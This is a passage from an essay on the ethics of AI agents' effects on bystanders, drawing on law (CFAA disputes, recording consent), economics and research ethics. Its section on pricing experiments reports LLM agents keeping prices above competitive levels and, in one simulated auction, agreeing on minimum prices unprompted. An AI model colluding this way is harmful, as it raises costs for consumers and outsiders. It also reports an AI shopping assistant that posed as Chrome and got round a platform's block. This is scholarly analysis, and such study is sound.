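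Co-owners are a less obvious case. If two sisters share a house, one may invite a friend to stay, and the other usually cannot treat the friend as a trespasser. The first sister doesn't need to waive any of the second's rights, because living in a shared house normally includes having guests. Her invitation lets the friend use shared rooms such as the kitchen, but it doesn't permit the friend to read the absent sister's letters.

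One owner's invitation may also not be enough if another owner objects. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), police asked to search a couple's house. The wife agreed, but the husband, who was present, refused. The US Supreme Court held that her consent did not make the search reasonable with respect to him. A landlord has even less authority over tenants than one occupant has over another. The landlord of the neighbours' building could let the van use the forecourt, but could not consent on the neighbours' behalf to having their sleep disturbed.

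Elected representatives bind people who voted against them and people who did not vote. A voter who may not tax a neighbour can help elect somebody who may. This is consistent with Locke's premise because the representative's authority comes from a public office with its own procedures and limits, not from a private power to tax that each voter already had. An AI agent's user holds no such office. Even if most of the street had ordered from the same haulier, their orders would not give the haulier a council's authority over the other residents.

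Self-defence is different again, because the person harmed has usually not waived anything. If a robber is beating a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may hit back, and the shop's guard may hit the robber on the shopkeeper's behalf. By attacking, the robber lost the claim not to be hit. The guard either exercises the shopkeeper's privilege, as section 345 allows, or relies on the separate privilege that most legal systems give people to defend others. This case fits the argument quite well, because the guard does have permission to use force, but only against the robber.

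A company's security agent could have a similar permission to shut out a computer that is attacking the company's network. But suppose the attacker is working through a hijacked computer in a clinic, which has itself attacked nobody. If the agent breaks into that computer and wipes its files, the company needs a different justification, such as necessity.

Commercial law contains an exception to the fourth premise. Someone leaves a watch for repair with a jeweller who also sells watches, and the jeweller sells it to an honest customer. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, the customer usually becomes the owner, although the jeweller never owned the watch. In Hohfeld's terms, the law gives the jeweller a power to transfer the watch but no liberty to use it, so the sale is valid but still wrongs the owner. Legislators made the rule to protect buyers and limited it to owners who chose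 to leave their goods with a dealer. Bystanders to an AI agent's dealings have not entrusted the user with anything.

The third premise has an exception as well. An agent can get permission directly from the person it affects, for example when a shop announces that AI agents may buy from it. The principal's consent then isn't needed to answer the shop's complaint. An agent also doesn't need anyone's permission to do what everyone is free to do, such as look up the time of high tide.

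### When the platform says no

The argument has been tested most extensively in disputes over online accounts, where the account holder gives software access and the platform forbids it. The platform has a relationship with the account holder, but it is not a party to the agreement between the account holder and the software's maker.

Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered users a chance to win $100 for recruiting friends, and with their permission it sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet address, but the company switched to other addresses. Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking statute, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

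In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, found for Facebook on this claim. It accepted that users' permission was enough at first, but held that once Facebook expressly refused, Power Ventures needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data, and Facebook, whose servers held it. The court compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank. The friend's permission to open the box does not oblige the bank to let him in.

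Amazon relied on this case in its dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's account. In a letter demanding that the company stop, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon had put up a barrier in August, and according to the letter, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got round it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

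On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. An appeals panel soon suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

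On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. It did not decide that a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore saw the user as the one who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The digital-rights group EFF had argued much the same in a brief supporting Perplexity.

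The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It left open the possibility that a company accesses a website if it has more control over its agent or if its servers contact the site directly. That may matter a good deal, because many agents now run on their developers' machines rather than on users' machines.

Calling the agent a tool doesn't give the user any new permission. If the user is the one who enters Amazon, any rules that bind the user apply to the visit. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which can support claims for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives the example of hiQ, a data company that won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over scraping public profiles but later lost on breach of contract. The case ended with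 a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

Amazon has since turned to contract too, relying on its customers' consent to its terms. On 10 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused its request to revisit the August ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that its access broke Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

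The block also shows how little Perplexity won in August. In Hohfeld's terms, the ruling concerned Perplexity's duty under these anti-hacking statutes, which it probably does not breach by helping a customer shop. The ruling did not give Perplexity or its users a claim requiring Amazon to let the assistant in. Amazon may still block it, much as the salad's owner may hold on to the dish.

### The case for letting users choose their helper

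Some lawyers and economists think that a platform's refusal should not always determine whether an agent is authorised. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that courts applying the CFAA should presume that an agent inherits its user's authorisation as long as it is doing the user's errand, regardless of whose server it runs on. The presumption would fail if the company behind the agent used the visit for a project of its own, such as collecting data from the account of a shopper who had let the agent in to buy shoes.

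Wu relies partly on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. His department forbade searches for such purposes, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the CFAA, because he was allowed into that part of the database. Wu treats Amazon's objection to Comet as the same kind of restriction. The customer's password still works, and Amazon objects only to the software she uses with it.

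On this view, an agent gets its permission from the user and so can have no more than the user has. Wu and Amazon disagree about how much permission the user can give. Wu thinks a customer's right to enter her account includes entering it through any software that does as she asks, while Amazon thinks she has a right to enter only by the means it allows. The means can matter, as in the *Power Ventures* example, where the man who brings a shotgun into the bank has his friend's permission and a working key. But a shotgun threatens everyone in the bank, while a browser that compares kettles mostly threatens Amazon's control over what its customers see. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. According to Cooley, that evidence consisted of claims that the assistant might not pick the best product or price for the user, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince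 the court.

Amazon's conduct also makes its position look less principled. Its Buy for Me feature shops on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done so to anyone using Perplexity's assistant.

Still, a refusal doesn't need a good motive to count. A householder can turn away a visitor out of snobbery. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman said that if websites can make any visit unlawful by putting a condition in their terms, ordinary people will break the law without knowing it. But he also said that Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and asked why the law should not back them.

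Zhang and Xu (2026) approach the dispute as economists in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the user's account already has. The proxy acts in the user's name, and the user can revoke that authority. The right covers only how users exercise their existing permissions and does not add to them.

In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each first spend money or effort that is useful mainly in this relationship, such as adapting an agent to one shop's website. They then bargain over the gains and divide them by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could have joined.

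A platform's right to refuse an agent can discourage investment in it. Suppose an agent that works well in a particular shop would create gains of $120,000, but the provider must first spend $45,000 adapting it. If the platform can shut the agent out, the gains depend on all three parties taking part, so each gets a third, or $40,000. The provider expects to lose $5,000 and doesn't build the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

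Now suppose the user has a protected right to delegate, and the user and the provider could obtain $90,000 of the gains without the platform's cooperation. The platform then adds only $30,000 when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share falls to $10,000 and the other two get $55,000 each, so the provider builds the agent.

A protected right creates a different problem, because the provider does not bear all the costs. Suppose the agent leaks information about the user's friends, causing them $20,000 of harm that a $5,000 safeguard would have prevented. The provider gains nothing by adding the safeguard. Zhang and Xu therefore propose a third arrangement, certified delegation. The platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets checkable standards, such as those on authorisation, security and how much data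 it takes. It may still refuse any agent that fails them. In the example, the provider would now pay $50,000 in all, receive $55,000 and prevent the leak.

Zhang and Xu find that platform control does better where privacy among connected users or harm to third parties matters most, though they do not claim that one arrangement is always best. They present their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any actual dispute. In Hohfeld's terms, certification would turn the user's bare liberty into something closer to a claim against the platform. That seems a reasonable way to limit a large platform's veto, especially when the platform mainly wants to keep shoppers on its own pages.

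The user's friends are not a party to the bargaining, and the model counts harm to them as a cost to keep down. A certificate does not record their agreement. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that expose third parties' data outside the scope of the authorised task, but the user authorises the task. If the user asks for a file on a friend's debts, exposing the friend's data falls within that scope. A standard that limits how much data an agent collects might make the file shorter, but the user's permission still could not make it acceptable to the friend.

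### One person's notetaker on everyone's call

An AI notetaker joins an online meeting, records it and writes a summary. In August 2025 Justin Brewer filed a proposed class action against Otter.ai, which makes one. He had no account with Otter, and alleged that its notetaker had recorded, without his consent, a meeting he attended. The complaint also alleged that Otter used such recordings to train its software and left its account holders to get other people's permission. These are still allegations, and *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, by the privacy lawyer Jennifer Ruehr, describes the training as a claim. It also describes a newer complaint that a notetaker from another company, Granola, joined video calls without participants' knowledge.

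Brewer had joined the meeting, but on his account he was an outsider to the arrangement between Otter and its customer. If five people are on a call and one of them turns on a notetaker, that person's consent covers only themselves, and the other four may still have complaints.

American federal law generally allows one party to a conversation to record it, or to let someone else do so, without telling the others. This is consistent with the rule that one person cannot waive another's rights, because federal law gives the others no claim against being recorded in this way. California's Invasion of Privacy Act does give them a claim, since it requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. The permission an account holder can give a notetaker therefore depends on what local law allows the account holder to do in person.

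The company's own use of the recording is a separate matter. Wu cites Californian decisions that treated a vendor as an extension of one party to a conversation when it recorded for that party and did not use the data itself. Other courts are stricter and consider whether the vendor is able to use the data for its own purposes. If Otter trained its software on the recordings, it would have trouble under either test. The customer used Otter to write up the meeting, not to improve Otter's product, so the case would fall under Wu's exception.

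Asking for consent is easier with a notetaker than it was with Rob Pike's email, because everyone concerned is already on the call. The notetaker can announce itself and wait for each person to agree before it starts recording. Even this may not be enough when the notetaker belongs to the boss and one person on the call is a new employee, since objecting could hurt the employee's standing at work. Nobody can easily ask everyone on a pavement. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* reports that people whom Meta's AI glasses allegedly recorded without their knowledge have proposed to join a suit over the glasses as a separate class. Passers-by had no occasion to accept Meta's terms, even if the wearer did.

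Recording a call can violate the rights of someone who isn't on it, even if everyone on the call has agreed. Suppose five doctors discuss a patient and all agree to have a notetaker present. Each has waived any complaint about the recording of their own words. But they owe the patient a duty to keep the illness confidential, and their agreement does not release them from that duty.

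## Which losses to outsiders wrong them

The five doctors needed their patient's agreement because they owed the patient confidentiality. Many losses to outsiders involve no such duty, as when a shopper misses the last sofa in a sale. So a bystander may have no valid complaint about what an AI agent did, even if they never agreed to it.

### Losses and wrongs

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished two senses of "harm". An interest is something a person has a stake in, such as health, income or sleep. Feinberg pointed out that nature or bad luck can block an interest, but only people can "invade" one. In *Harm to Others* (1984), which asks what the criminal law may forbid, he counted a setback to an interest as a harm only if it is "the consequence of wrongful acts or omissions by others". Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*,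 explain that an act is wrongful in this sense if it violates the person's rights.

For simplicity, any setback counts as a loss here, and an act wrongs someone if it goes against a claim of theirs in Hohfeld's sense. Kogelmann and Carroll imagined Taylor Swift retiring from music. Her fans would be devastated, but she would not wrong them, because they have no right to more songs. An act can also wrong someone without causing them a loss. An agent that reads a stranger's private messages and does nothing with them wrongs the stranger, even if the stranger never suffers for it.

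### The last table and the five o'clock van

An externality is a transaction's effect, good or bad, on someone who is not party to it. Economists call an externality pecuniary if it reaches people only through prices. In an example from Kogelmann and Carroll, a new pizzeria opens down the street from an old one and takes some of its customers by selling cheaper pizzas. A technological externality reaches people in some other way, by damaging their bodies or property or using up their time. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river that other people drink from.

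Suppose an AI agent books the last table at a restaurant, and another diner has to stay at home. Restaurants rarely raise their prices as they fill up, so the diner loses out through availability rather than price, but the loss is otherwise like a pecuniary externality. The agent whose early delivery wakes the neighbours causes a technological externality. A rough test is whether the loss would still have occurred if prices and availability had stayed the same. The diner would have lost nothing, but the neighbours would still have been woken. By this test, an unwanted email and a crawler that slows down someone's server also cause technological externalities.

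Economists mostly disregard the first kind because one person's loss is another's gain. If a new office brings more customers to a sandwich shop and the price rises from £4 to £5, each regular customer loses a pound and the shop gains it. But nobody gains from the neighbours' tiredness, because the householder would have gained just as much from the cheap slot if the whole street had slept through it.

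This distinction does not settle who has been wronged. A van that unloads at noon also makes noise, but the neighbours can hardly complain about it. A trader who drives up the price of rice by spreading false rumours of a shortage wrongs the people who buy it, even though they lose only money, through the higher price. Still, a loss that comes only through prices or availability usually wrongs no one, and there are good arguments for treating it that way.

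### Disappointed competitors

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that causing people a loss does not always wrong them. Anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's "wasted exertion and their disappointment". Mill thought everyone was better off if people pursued their aims undeterred by such losses. Society therefore recognises "no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared them. It steps in only when someone has succeeded by fraud, treachery or force.

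Mill's examples are rivals who entered a contest, so applying his conclusion to outsiders requires a reason that does not depend on having entered it. Kogelmann and Carroll offer one. They were answering the philosopher Richard Endörfer, who argued that severe losses caused by price changes are harms that the state has some reason to prevent. In his example, Ann lives on what she earns from an apple stall, and she has to close when a company starts selling good pears very cheaply next to her. Endörfer compared her with villagers whose livers are damaged because a drug company dumps waste in their river.

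Kogelmann and Carroll asked which of Ann's rights the pear seller had violated by competing with her. It cannot be a right not to face competition, because the pear seller would have that right too, and Ann would violate it by selling apples. It cannot be a right to a successful business either, since the state could honour that only by subsidising failing shops or forcing people to use them. A right to employment is more plausible, but it would be a right to reasonably satisfying work, not to a particular stall, so the pear seller does not violate it as long as Ann can find another job. This argument does not depend on Ann having agreed to compete, so it would also cover a pensioner who has never run a business and finds that apples now cost more.

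Endörfer rejected the reply that people in a market consent to its price effects, and Kogelmann and Carroll agreed with him. They defend price competition by arguing that it takes nothing people have a right to, so it doesn't need the consent of those it affects.

The argument is harder to accept when a price rise can kill people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that in the Bengal famine of 1943, wartime spending pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could afford, and that many starved although the harvest had not been exceptionally bad. They had grounds for complaint, but mainly against a government that could have got food or money to them, and less against each person who bought rice at the market price.

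Even when a loss would wrong nobody, it can be a reason to avoid causing it. Hayden Wilkinson, the other philosopher Kogelmann and Carroll were replying to, thinks that people should sometimes change what they buy because their purchases affect the prices others pay. Someone might also let a stranger have the last table at a restaurant after hearing that it is the stranger's anniversary. This would be kind, but the stranger could not have demanded it.

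### When the market fails

Mill's exemption does not cover fraud or force, so it does not protect an AI agent that books under false names or breaks into a rival's account. It is less obvious whom such an agent wrongs. Suppose the pear seller's agent falsely tells shoppers that the pears are organic. The shoppers have a right not to be deceived. Ann loses their custom, but she had no right to it and nobody lied to her. Yet she seems to have a complaint of her own. Cornell (2020) argued from such cases that a person can be wronged even when nobody violates their rights. If he is right, Feinberg's test is slightly too narrow, and a bystander may have a complaint about an agent's dishonesty to somebody else.

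Collusion is missing from Mill's list, but his argument for free trade does not protect it. He called trade "a social act", which society may in principle control, and defended leaving sellers alone because this gives people cheap, good products, not because of individual liberty. Buyers keep sellers in check because they are equally free to go elsewhere. When sellers fix a price together, buyers have nowhere else to go, so this argument for leaving sellers alone fails.

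The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath generalised this idea in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argued that seeking profit at other people's expense needs a justification, and that the best one is how competition benefits everyone. Under certain conditions, competition leads to an efficient result, in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. The conditions include that buyers know what they are getting, that no seller is large enough to set the price, and that production does not harm outsiders. Real markets meet these conditions only partly, and the law cannot enforce all of them, so Heath concluded that firms have a moral duty not to profit from these failures. They should compete on price and quality, not by polluting, misleading customers or keeping rivals out. They should also accept the market price rather than try to manipulate it.

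Heath's account explains why taking a customer with a better price differs from waking a street to save on a delivery. Competition works through better prices, whereas the householder and the haulier save money by making the neighbours lose sleep. On this account, losses caused by prices are no longer exempt when the price comes from market power or deception.

One difficulty is that meeting more of the conditions does not always improve matters, as economists have known since the 1950s. If a cartel of polluting factories charges high prices, it sells less and pollutes less, so breaking it up may leave the people downstream worse off. Heath was aware of this problem, which makes his duties rules of thumb rather than exact guides. A second difficulty matters more for bystanders. The account specifies what a firm must not do, but the inefficiency of a market does not identify anyone with a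 right against the firm, so that right has to be added. For price-fixing, a plausible candidate is a right that sellers who present themselves as competitors do not secretly act as a single seller. Everyone can have this right at once, including the sellers when they go shopping, which was not true of Ann's right to face no competition.

### What pricing agents do in experiments

Economists have used simulated markets to test whether AI agents would fix prices on their own. They compare the agents' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the firms would charge.

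Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two firms a pricing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set their prices at the same time, then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or telling them that the rival was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92.

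Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts. One prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, and the average price in those 21 runs was 1.69. The other only repeated that profit was the goal, and it led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt looks like an instruction to fix prices. The agents' notes to themselves contained some plans to avoid a price war, and when the researchers inserted such plans into other notes, the agents set slightly higher prices. In February 2026 the researchers reran the second prompt with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79.

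Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that having more sellers eventually helps, as might be expected. Their agents ran on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most had instructions to care about profits far into the future.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two far-sighted agents | 22% |
| Three far-sighted agents | 36% |
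| Four far-sighted agents | 11% |
| Five far-sighted agents | 3% |
| One far-sighted and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |

Four sellers are not always enough to keep prices down, though. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four firms for 200 rounds with the cheapest models from four companies, and measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopolist the sellers captured. Four agents running on Anthropic's Claude captured 79%, four on Google's Gemini 72% and four on DeepSeek 24%. Four on OpenAI's GPT captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove too many customers away, which is even worse for buyers than a successful cartel. A market with one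 agent from each company was less collusive than the average of these four markets, but some other mixtures were more collusive. These were small models with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger ones may behave differently.

The way a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices, and an auditor who read only the prompts would miss this. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods. The cheaper seller makes every sale, so the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and set a range of prices with probabilities for many rounds at a time, moved towards the competitive level.

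Telling agents not to collude sometimes works, but a firm can't assume that one sentence in a prompt will be enough. In a further test by Keppo and colleagues with GPT-5-mini, two far-sighted agents charged 57% above the competitive price. When also told to avoid collusion, they charged 29% below it. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. The firms in that experiment chose quantities instead of prices, and GPT-5-mini was only one of the three models tested.

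In all these experiments the agents reached high prices without an agreement, which competition law generally requires for a finding of collusion. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of this legal meaning. There is also a moral case for requiring an agreement. A shopkeeper who keeps prices up because a cut would start a price war has promised nothing to the shop across the road, and customers have no right to the lowest price she could afford. But Keppo and colleagues point out that high prices hurt consumers whatever process produced them. Heath's account also seems to count against the firms, since their agents are managing the price level between them. Still, it is hard to say that a firm wrongs its customers if it neither intended nor could have expected its agent to do this. It has less of an excuse once it has seen the agent hold prices up, or if it picks the prompt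 that keeps them highest.

Agents that can communicate can also form an ordinary cartel. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices without being told to. One seller's agent proposed that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round. Such an agreement is much harder to defend as independent pricing.

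Customers who buy in these markets are counterparts to the seller, but outsiders to any arrangement among the sellers' agents. Agreeing to pay a price does not mean agreeing to how the sellers arrived at it. In Lee's simulated market, fewer than 2% of customers buy nothing when every firm charges the competitive price, and about 24% buy nothing at the monopoly price. Customers who buy nothing are bystanders because they made no deal with anyone, and they have no purchase record to show that they lost anything.

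### RealPage and the tenants

The best-known real dispute of this kind concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords each day. The software advises landlords but does not sign leases for them, so it is not quite an AI agent. Federal prosecutors said that it used confidential data shared among competing landlords, and that this let them compete less and raise rents. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

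The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and reached a proposed settlement with it in November 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), but it agreed to stop surveying the market for private information (ProPublica). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026. Under its terms, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and must not train its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). North Carolina's own case was still ongoing at the time.

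Tenants began suing RealPage and about fifty large landlords in late 2022. The lawsuits ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee had approved by mid-October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling landlords denied wrongdoing but agreed to change how they do business. The court never decided who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

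There is no finding that tenants paid too much because of the software. In reviewing the case for such tools, Fisher (2025) describes some evidence suggesting that they make rents follow the market more closely, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. Some theoretical models also suggest that better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut one another when demand is high. These points support pricing software in general, and a landlord could get most of the benefits without its competitors' private data. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the government's theory, because prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent lost access to its rival's price history. Their sellers were simulated and did not rent out homes, so this is only indirect evidence about rents.

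Tenants choose their flats, sign their leases and can look elsewhere, so a high rent alone does not wrong them on Mill's view or Heath's. But they were outside the arrangement under which landlords allegedly pooled their data. They had no reason to know about it, and looking elsewhere helps much less if the landlord down the road uses the same software and data. If the allegations were true, the landlords wronged their tenants even though the tenants had signed leases.

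The settlement covers people who paid rent at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software. It leaves out people who couldn't afford those buildings and moved further from work, and tenants of nearby buildings without the software, whose rents may have risen as people priced out of the licensed buildings looked for homes there. A court can direct money only to people it can identify, and these losses are hard to trace to particular people. They are pecuniary externalities, but they come from an alleged wrong, so Mill's reasons for ignoring ordinary pecuniary externalities do not apply.

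### A million bookings

The case of the last table raises a further problem, because an agent can easily and constantly do what a person would do only now and then. Suppose a town has 100 restaurant tables on a Friday night and 80 people each want one. One of them is undecided, so her AI agent books five and plans to cancel four at the last minute. That leaves 95 tables for the other 79 people, and nobody loses anything. If 20 people's agents do the same, they take all 100 tables, so the other 60 people stay at home while 80 tables stand empty.

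An act that is permissible when one person does it may seem to stay permissible when many people do it. Ann hardly notices when one customer switches from her apples to pears, but she has to close when they all switch. The single customer doesn't wrong her, and it is hard to see how any of the customers does when they all switch. Each of the twenty diners could also point out that the others would have taken most of the tables anyway.

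The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes the pain of each of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony. Parfit thought that they were all acting wrongly, since an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Unlike Ann's customers, the torturers are violating their victims' rights. Parfit's example is therefore a reply to the excuse that each contribution is tiny, but it does not show that the diners had any right to the tables.

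Ann's case differs from the restaurants because her customers eat the pears, while the twenty diners use only a fifth of their tables. Mill excused the winners of a contest because everyone benefits when people are free to pursue what they want, but nobody benefits from an empty table that others wanted. A right against others holding scarce places they don't mean to use also passes the test that everyone can have it at once. That does not prove that the right exists, but such a right is more plausible than a right to be spared competition. It probably allows a person to hold two tables for an hour while a friend decides, since most people would want that freedom themselves.

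Resale differs because the places do get used. In Britain, resellers have used software to book driving-test slots in bulk and sell them to learners for more than the official fee. A public body had decided to hand out the slots at a fixed fee to people who waited. A defender could say that resale gives the slots to the learners who value them most, and that the reseller gains whatever the learner loses, but willingness to pay is a poor guide to who needs a test most. The resellers don't teach anyone to drive or add any tests. By Heath's standard, they are not competing on price or quality. They profit by creating a shortage for everyone else, and where they also use false names or other people's details, Mill's exception for fraud applies.

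Agents can shut people out even if they book only what their users need. If a clinic releases forty appointments at eight each morning, patients with agents could take them all within a second, leaving none for those who telephone. *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others* (Robertson, 2020) considers a similar problem in medical research, where people who receive an experimental treatment may become better able to compete with others for a scarce ventilator, a grade or a win in court. It concludes that such research is typically permissible, and distinguishes these losses from direct harms such as infecting a bystander. By the same reasoning, a patient who uses an agent to get one appointment wrongs nobody. The callers have a better complaint against the clinic, which could keep some appointments for them or draw lots.

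Scale matters more for companies than for their users. If a company releases an assistant that holds five tables by default and a million diners use it, the company's one decision has the same effect as a million diners each deciding to hold five tables. Many of those diners may not know about the four extra tables. The company cannot say that its contribution was too small to matter, or that it could not have foreseen what everyone else would do, because it set the default for all of them. It could avoid most of the problem by having the assistant hold one table at a time.

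## Harm as a side effect and harm by using someone

When an AI agent breaches a bystander's right and nobody who could waive that right has done so, the people who deployed the agent need a justification other than consent. Medical researchers have had to look for one too, because they normally need people's consent to enrol them in a trial, but a trial can also endanger people who never enrolled.

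### People who never enrolled

*Risk to bystanders in clinical trials* (Eyal, 2019) defined research bystanders as people who take no part in a study but may be affected by it. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (SACHRP, 2022), a set of recommendations from a committee that advises the US health secretary, gives many examples. If residents agree to live in a building that recycles its wastewater as an experiment, their visitors also face any risk from the water. A patient who receives gene therapy may shed the virus that delivers it, and relatives may catch it. A study that finds a gene for early dementia in one person also reveals something about that person's siblings.

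In the Tuskegee study, the most notorious case, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama for forty years without treating them. Beginning in 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

American research rules still contain little about bystanders. Seema Shah, a bioethicist, explained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that the boards that review trials have a duty to protect only the subjects, so for bystanders "no one is on the hook". Shah had chaired a panel on a trial that made this gap obvious.

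### The Zika panel

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test a vaccine. In 2016 two US government research institutes received a proposal to do this with Zika, a virus that is usually mild in adults but can severely damage the brain of a fetus. The institutes set up a panel of nine experts, whose report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), considered the volunteers separately from everyone else.

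The main known danger to volunteers was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that follows about one or two Zika infections in every 10,000. The panel thought the known risks were comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people. Because much about the virus was still unknown, the panel held that only a high social benefit could justify the risks.

A volunteer could infect other people through sex, a mosquito bite or a blood transfusion, and an infected pregnant woman could pass the virus to her fetus. In an American registry of infected women, 11% of those exposed in the first three months of pregnancy had a fetus or baby with birth defects. Researchers had found the virus in semen as late as 93 days after infection, but most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than ten days. The panel considered enrolling only women, because researchers could screen and counsel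 them directly, whereas a male volunteer's partner might not know about the trial.

The panel concluded that researchers must reduce third parties' risks to near zero, because these people generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. It also worried about losing the public trust that later vaccine trials would need. A more valuable trial could therefore justify more risk to the volunteers but not to their partners.

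The panel decided against a trial at that time, and not only because of the risk to bystanders. Other researchers were already planning to test vaccines in places where Zika was spreading, and according to an account by panel members for The Hastings Center, it was unclear whether deliberate infection would save enough time to justify the risks. The decision is therefore weak evidence for the near-zero rule, since a panel that only weighed risks against benefits could have reached it too. Works in Progress' *Life in the time of Zika* includes a volunteer's account of a later screening call for a trial that involved getting the virus.

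In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), most of the panel then proposed a new kind of review. According to UW Medicine, the agencies that fund research would keep a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives. The agencies would also watch for two features in proposals: a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and disputed risks combined with a social value that depends heavily on circumstances. Nobody would ask the bystanders for consent, but a small group from the list would review any proposal with both features and publish its opinion on whether the trial should proceed and with what precautions.

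### The argument from use

If it is wrong to infect a volunteer without consent, it may seem at least as wrong to endanger a volunteer's partner without consent. Two philosophers have argued otherwise. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, held that bystanders' consent is more often unnecessary than participants' consent, even when the risks are similarly substantial. Frowe (2020), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, criticised proposals for a very low ceiling on bystander risk that stays the same however much good a trial might do. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

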